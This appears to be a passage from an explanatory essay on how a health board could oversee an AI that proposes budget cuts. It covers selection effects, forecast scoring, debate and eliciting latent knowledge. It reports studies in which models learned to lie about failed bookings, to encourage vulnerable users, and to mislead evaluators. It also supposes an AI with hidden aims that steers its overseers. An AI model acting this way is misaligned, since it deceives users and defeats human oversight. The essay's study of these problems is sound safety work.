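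A limit requires no forecast of how many people will become ill, but the board has to know which services protect against the same harm so that cuts to them can be counted together. If the AI cuts the clinics, pharmacy advice and school campaigns by 9% each, it stays within three separate limits but reduces all the help that smokers get. To set a limit safely below a threshold, the board also needs some idea of where the threshold is, such as how many advisers the training course needs.

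Periodically comparing the current state with a fixed starting point requires less prediction, because the board looks at what has already happened. Once a year, the AI could present all the changes since the start as a single proposal, and the board could vote on whether it would have approved them together.

The review still has to separate the effect of the cuts from other causes. If tobacco taxes rise, more people may quit even as the clinics shrink. The board could keep one district on its original budget for comparison, though that district would then miss any real improvements. An annual review would also come too late if the training course closed between reviews, and the board would find only harms that had already started to appear. It would miss lung disease in the first nine reviews unless it used an early measure such as the number of people who quit.

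Odum wanted higher authorities to consider the whole, but he doubted they would. They get caught up in their own procedures and leave decisions to lower levels by default, and politicians find it easier to decide about one piece of land than about a region. The board could make its review harder to neglect by stopping further cuts automatically until it has voted.

Judging plans as well as steps brings back the most long-range judgement. With each package, the AI could show what the service would look like after five more years of similar changes. The board can see without a model of disease that removing one adviser a month from a staff of 20 leaves none after 20 months. But to decide whether more surgery is worth a smaller clinic service, the board needs a view about later illness and about what the region ought to value.

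People may also review whole plans more attentively, since Claude Code's users reject them far more often than single commands. The board should still vote on the steps, because a whole plan gives the AI more opportunity to include something harmful that nobody notices.

A written plan can also help when the board's values change, because it can record why the original members wanted to keep the clinics and what evidence would have changed their minds. Later members could still close the clinics, but they could check whether they wanted to because they had learned something about smoking or only because they had got used to having fewer clinics.

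## When the AI predicts better than its overseers

A cumulative limit, an annual review and a written plan all help the board judge a series of steps, but the board still relies on its own forecasts. An AI that forecasts better than the board might find a package that the board will approve in March and defend at every review, but would have refused if its members had known how many people would have lung disease ten years later.

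To find such a package on purpose, the AI has to predict both its consequences and the board's verdict. The verdict is much easier to learn to predict, because the board votes every month and explains its reasons in the minutes, whereas the effects on lung disease take ten years to appear. An AI could therefore become very good at predicting what the board will approve while still being mediocre at predicting disease.

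### Honest advice, selection and hidden aims

Quite different causes can lead an AI to propose a step that the board would later regret, and a remedy for one cause may not fix another.

The AI may be honest and know more than the board. Suppose it expects the clinic closures to cause 30 extra cases of lung disease and says so. The board may not believe it, or may never see the prediction because the AI also predicts 500 other effects and the briefing is one page long. Somebody has to choose which effects to include, and that choice depends partly on values. If the AI is honest, the board still needs to ask good questions, but it doesn't need to detect lies.

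Selection can also produce bad proposals when the AI has no intention to mislead. If training reinforces whatever the board approves, it will reinforce some proposals that the board approved only because it overrated them. The AI can end up favouring packages that hide lung disease without knowing anything about the disease.

Finally, the AI may have its own aims and try to win the board's approval. It would then have good reason to forecast accurately wherever the board can check, since a good record earns trust, and to mislead the board only on the few questions that matter to those aims.

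### Choosing the best-looking of 100 proposals

The effect of selection is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the AI draws up 100 proposals. Their true values average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. The board misjudges each proposal by a random amount, also with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If values and errors are independent and follow the normal distribution, the apparent values have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning proposal has an expected apparent value of:

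2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5

Half of this is error, so the winner is really worth about 1.8, even though the board is as likely to underrate a typical proposal as to overrate it. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the "optimizer's curse" in 2006.

The board still does better than it would by picking a proposal at random, which would be worth 0 on average. If it knows how large its errors usually are, it can halve each apparent value before deciding whether the proposal is worth its cost. Considering more proposals also helps, as long as the errors follow this pattern.

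The board always picks the proposal that looks best. But suppose one proposal in 1,000 is a trick that looks worth 8 units to the board and actually does 5 units of harm. The scheme to drop the survey question and then close the clinics might be one, if both parts were in a single proposal.

| Proposals considered | True value of the winner without tricks | Chance that at least one is a trick | Average true value of the winner with tricks |
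|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | Over 99.9% | −5.0 |

The board's judgement is equally good in every row, but the results get worse because a wider search is more likely to find the rare proposal that the board badly misjudges. An AI that can predict the board's verdicts has the same effect as a wider search, since it can go straight to the proposals that will look best to the board. A board that did well with one AI may therefore do badly with a more capable one, even if the board is just as careful.

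### Models that learned to exploit their raters

Training on people's ratings is a search of this kind, because it tries many behaviors and reinforces the ones people rate highly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to tell the user that the booking had gone through.

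In another setting, users told the model that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rated good advice highly, but some were easily influenced and preferred encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background. It encouraged them and gave everyone else good advice. The model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

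Two obvious safeguards had mixed results. When the researchers used another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety training improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

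The researchers designed the simulated users to have these weaknesses, so the experiment doesn't show how common they are in real people. It is good evidence that an AI will find a weakness during training, even if only a small minority of users have it. A budget AI might similarly learn that one district's managers never question a proposal labelled "efficiency", and make its worst proposals there.

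In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then paid people to judge whether the outputs were correct, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. For the question-answering model, they tried two training rewards, one based on judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbots.

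| Measure | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong judgements before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong judgements after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

The models' outputs were barely more correct after training, so nearly all of the extra approval was a mistake. Each question had only two possible answers, so people judging the model trained on the specific reward did worse than chance. That model had learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers. Programs written after training were harder to read, contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, and could pass all of an evaluator's own tests while being wrong.

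More time would probably have helped the evaluators, and a health board has weeks. But each of the evaluators' tasks had a correct answer that they could in principle have found, an advantage the board lacks.

The GPT-4o update and the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, both from 2025, showed the same problem with real people. The AI only had to become good at earning the next rating, which didn't require it to predict anything far ahead.

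### How AI forecasters compare with people

AI has also caught up with the best human forecasters on many questions about the world. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's October article *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the Cup, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. People still took the top four places in the individual ranking, and a team of all 274 AI systems lost to the professionals by about 12 points, so a board would need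 to choose its AI forecaster carefully.

A third comparison, ForecastBench, uses a scale on which perfect forecasts score 100 and answering 50% to every question scores 50. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. The best humans and AI systems are therefore still closer to the score for guessing than to a perfect score.

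Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI has matched superforecasters. The company, which sells human forecasts, points out that the superforecasters' score comes from 2024, when they worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, and that one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had seen. This matters for the health board because no prediction market covers its clinics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and the institute promises a new round of human forecasts. However, the two Metaculus results used current human forecasters, so AI has probably reached parity on short-range questions.

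These questions cover very short periods. The Cup season that began on 28 August 2026 ends on 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026). The effect of the clinic closures on lung disease takes about 30 times as long as that season. ForecastBench adds a new AI system to its main ranking after only 50 days.

Most contest questions also ask what will happen, but the board needs to know what will happen if it closes the clinics. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters.

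Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead. Boards may tend to close clinics when money is short, which also harms health in other ways. "If the clinics close, illness will rise" could then be an accurate forecast even if closing them had no effect on illness. AI systems could compare many more combinations of circumstances than people can, but nobody has yet shown how well this works for real policies.

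The AI's advantage may also shrink as the horizon lengthens, because some of the future is unpredictable for anyone. *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) defines the forecastability of an outcome as the amount by which present information reduces uncertainty about it. If that amount is at most ε, no forecaster can beat a simple baseline by more than ε on average. Suppose past experience gives an outcome a 50% chance, and present information reduces the uncertainty by only 0.03 bits. The best possible forecaster could do little better than answering 40% in some cases and 60% in others. Neither the AI nor the board could then predict the outcome much better than the baseline, though the AI might still be far better at predicting the vote.

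### Scoring the AI's forecasts on early results

The simplest way to use an AI's better foresight is to ask for its forecasts and record how accurate they are. With each package, the AI could state how many people will quit smoking after three months, a year and three years. The board would compare these figures with the results and trust the AI's forecasts about lung disease if its early forecasts were good. This could work well with an honest AI, and it would also show if an honest AI was overconfident.

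The method assumes that a good short-range forecaster is also a good long-range one. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found an exception. They measured the correlation between AI models' general ability and the accuracy of their forecasts, which is positive when more capable models forecast better. In a simulated strategy game, the correlation was +0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and −0.42 for forecasts 210 turns ahead. In records of American measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962, it fell from +0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at 20 weeks. A board that chose its AI by the accuracy of its two-week forecasts would therefore have tended to choose one that forecast worse at 20 weeks.

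The more capable models were better at detecting fast growth, and they raised their highest estimates to match it. When the growth stopped, those estimates were far too high. The same happened with house prices and hyperinflation. Telling the models what the numbers described fixed this for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation. One model's answer included the possibility that a currency reform might end the inflation, but its central forecast was still about seven million times too high.

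The effect did not appear when growth followed a straight line, or in records of influenza, so it may not apply to smoking rates. The models were older than the best ones of late 2026. The finding matters most for things that can spread quickly and then stop, such as an epidemic or a fashion for a new app. The problem did not show up in yes-or-no forecasts, so a board that asked for a range of possible numbers would have a better chance of noticing it.

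People may have a similar weakness. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) suggests that forecasters who practise on short questions learn that things change more slowly than expected, which may mislead them on long ones. Forecasts of AI progress itself have often been too low. In one of Alexander's examples, from summer 2026, the best forecasters, human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year.

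Scoring can also give the AI a reason to steer the board. Suppose the region has a 70% chance of meeting its target for quitting if the clinics stay open and a 5% chance if they close. If the AI forecasts honestly, its expected Brier score (where lower is better) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if they stay open and 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05 if they close. Closing them gives the AI a better score because failure is easy to predict. The AI can get the board to close them by forecasting a 5% chance of success if they close and only 1% if they stay open. The first forecast is then accurate, and nobody tests the second because the clinics didn't stay open.

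The board could prevent this by sometimes choosing at random between the two options and giving extra weight to the forecasts for the option it rarely chooses. It could do this for small changes in a few districts, but for a large closure it would have to be willing to carry out a plan it thought was worse.

### How could anyone check a ten-year forecast?

A board can test some parts of a distant forecast now. It could ask the AI to predict lung disease in other regions where clinics closed 15 years ago, provided the AI has never seen the later figures. This comes closest to a real test, but AI models learn from so much text that it is hard to be sure they have not seen the answer. The method also works only for policies that somebody has already tried.

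The board can also check how the AI revises its forecasts. If the AI has used all its information, its upward and downward revisions should cancel out on average. Suppose it says that 40 packages each have a 10% chance of causing serious harm, and a year later its average estimate for the same packages has risen to 25%. It was probably understating the danger at first. But an AI that repeats the same wrong estimate every year would pass this test.

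Simulations can settle forecasting questions that real life cannot, because history happens only once. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used a game modelled on *Civilization*, in which players build rival empires. They saved a game, changed one thing, such as a country's form of government, and ran it again so that they could score forecasts about the effect of the change. Errors in forecasts of quantities such as the number of cities grew almost fivefold between 30 and 210 turns ahead. A similar test could show whether an AI can tell cause from coincidence in a game, but not whether it can do so in real cases such as smoking.

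None of these checks deals well with an AI that has aims of its own. Suppose the board sees a 50% chance that the AI is honest and a 50% chance that it is honest about everything the board can check within three years but understates later harm. The early results would be the same in either case, so by Bayes' theorem they would not change these probabilities, however many the board collected. Testing the AI on old closures would help only if the AI could not tell it was being tested.

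### Using a second AI to find the flaws

Another proposal is to have AI systems check one another. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested having two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. One AI could argue for closing the clinics, and the other would earn its reward by finding what the first had left out.

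There is some good evidence for this. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they could not read. People were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time unaided. When Wen and colleagues used questions from the same collection, a single AI arguing for its own answer made people's judgement worse, so having an opponent seems to make a large difference.

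However, Khan's debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed that each quotation was real. Debaters predicting lung disease in 2036 could not quote that year's figures, because they don't exist yet. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate did better than asking the judge directly when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. On other tasks the results were mixed.

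A second opinion is also worth much less if it repeats the mistakes of the first. In the example with 100 proposals and no tricks, averaging the judgements of two judges with independent errors of the same size, instead of relying on one, would raise the true value of the winner from about 1.8 to 2.0. A second judge who made exactly the same errors as the first would add nothing. Two AIs that learned from the same data might both fail to mention that the clinics also train the region's advisers. A debate about values has no correct answer for the judge to find, but the board can still learn from it what each side would give up.

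### Approving only what the board understands

The board could instead refuse any plan it does not understand. This would help with programs like those Wen and colleagues' model learned to write, which were both wrong and hard to read. It would also limit a search through 10,000 proposals, because many tricks depend on a connection that nobody on the board has noticed.

But everyone on the board can understand what it means to close a clinic without understanding the effects. The rule would therefore have to cover the AI's reasons as well, so that a member could explain in their own words why the AI prefers this package to last year's and what would have to be true for it to work. The board would refuse an odd combination of three small cuts if the only explanation were that the AI's model predicts a good result.

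The board would sometimes refuse a good plan because it couldn't see why the plan would work, just as a human overseer would have scored AlphaGo's best move badly. The board would lose more by following the rule as AI improves, since more of the best plans will be ones that nobody on the board could have worked out. A rival region that accepts its AI's unexplained advice may get better results for years, which would put pressure on the board to do the same. An AI that is good at predicting the board may also learn to give explanations that feel clear even when members don't understand its reasons. The board can test for this by asking members to predict what the AI would propose if the budget were 10% smaller. If they can't, they probably haven't understood its reasons.

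Harford raises a related concern about relying on accurate forecasts. People learn by working through the possibilities together, and a board that only receives a number misses that learning. If members made their own forecasts before seeing the AI's, they would keep some of that practice and could see where the forecasts differ.

### Finding out what the AI already knows

If the AI knows that a package will do harm, the board should ideally be able to find out by asking it. *Inaccessible information* (Christiano, 2020) explains why this is difficult. Developers can train an AI to predict what a person will say next, because they can compare the prediction with what the person says. To make these predictions, the AI may form a detailed picture of what the person is thinking, but if developers ask it to describe those thoughts, they have no similar way to check its answer. Christiano worried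 that an AI could use such knowledge for its own purposes while people could not use it for theirs.

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, turned this into a research problem called eliciting latent knowledge. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI might know the diamond was gone, but a person watching the screen would not.

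Suppose developers train the AI to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" and reward the answers that people judge correct. The AI could learn to report what it knows, or it could learn to predict what a person watching the screen would believe. Both strategies earn full reward when people judge correctly, but only the second does when the camera footage misleads them. Similarly, the health board's AI could answer "Will this package harm people?" with whatever the board would conclude from its monthly report.

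Researchers have made progress on simpler versions of this problem. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. A simple statistical test of the models' internal activity could still identify most of the right answers. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a fact while denying any knowledge of it. They then recovered the fact in several ways, including by writing the start of the model's reply.

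In both studies, the researchers had planted the knowledge, so they could tell when they had found it. Methods that work on planted examples may fail on natural ones. Wen and colleagues tried a test of internal activity that had scored 99.3% at detecting flaws other researchers had deliberately trained into a model, where guessing would score 50%. The test did no better than guessing on the misleading programs that had emerged from ordinary training. Reading an AI's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable aid to oversight, according to the UK AI Security Institute in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

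A method that worked would help most against selection and hidden aims, because the board would no longer depend on what the AI chose to tell it. The board would still learn only what the AI knows. The AI may have a clear record that it dropped a survey question to improve the figures, but it has only a forecast of how many people will have lung disease in ten years. Its most honest answer may be that the closures will cause between 5 and 80 extra cases.
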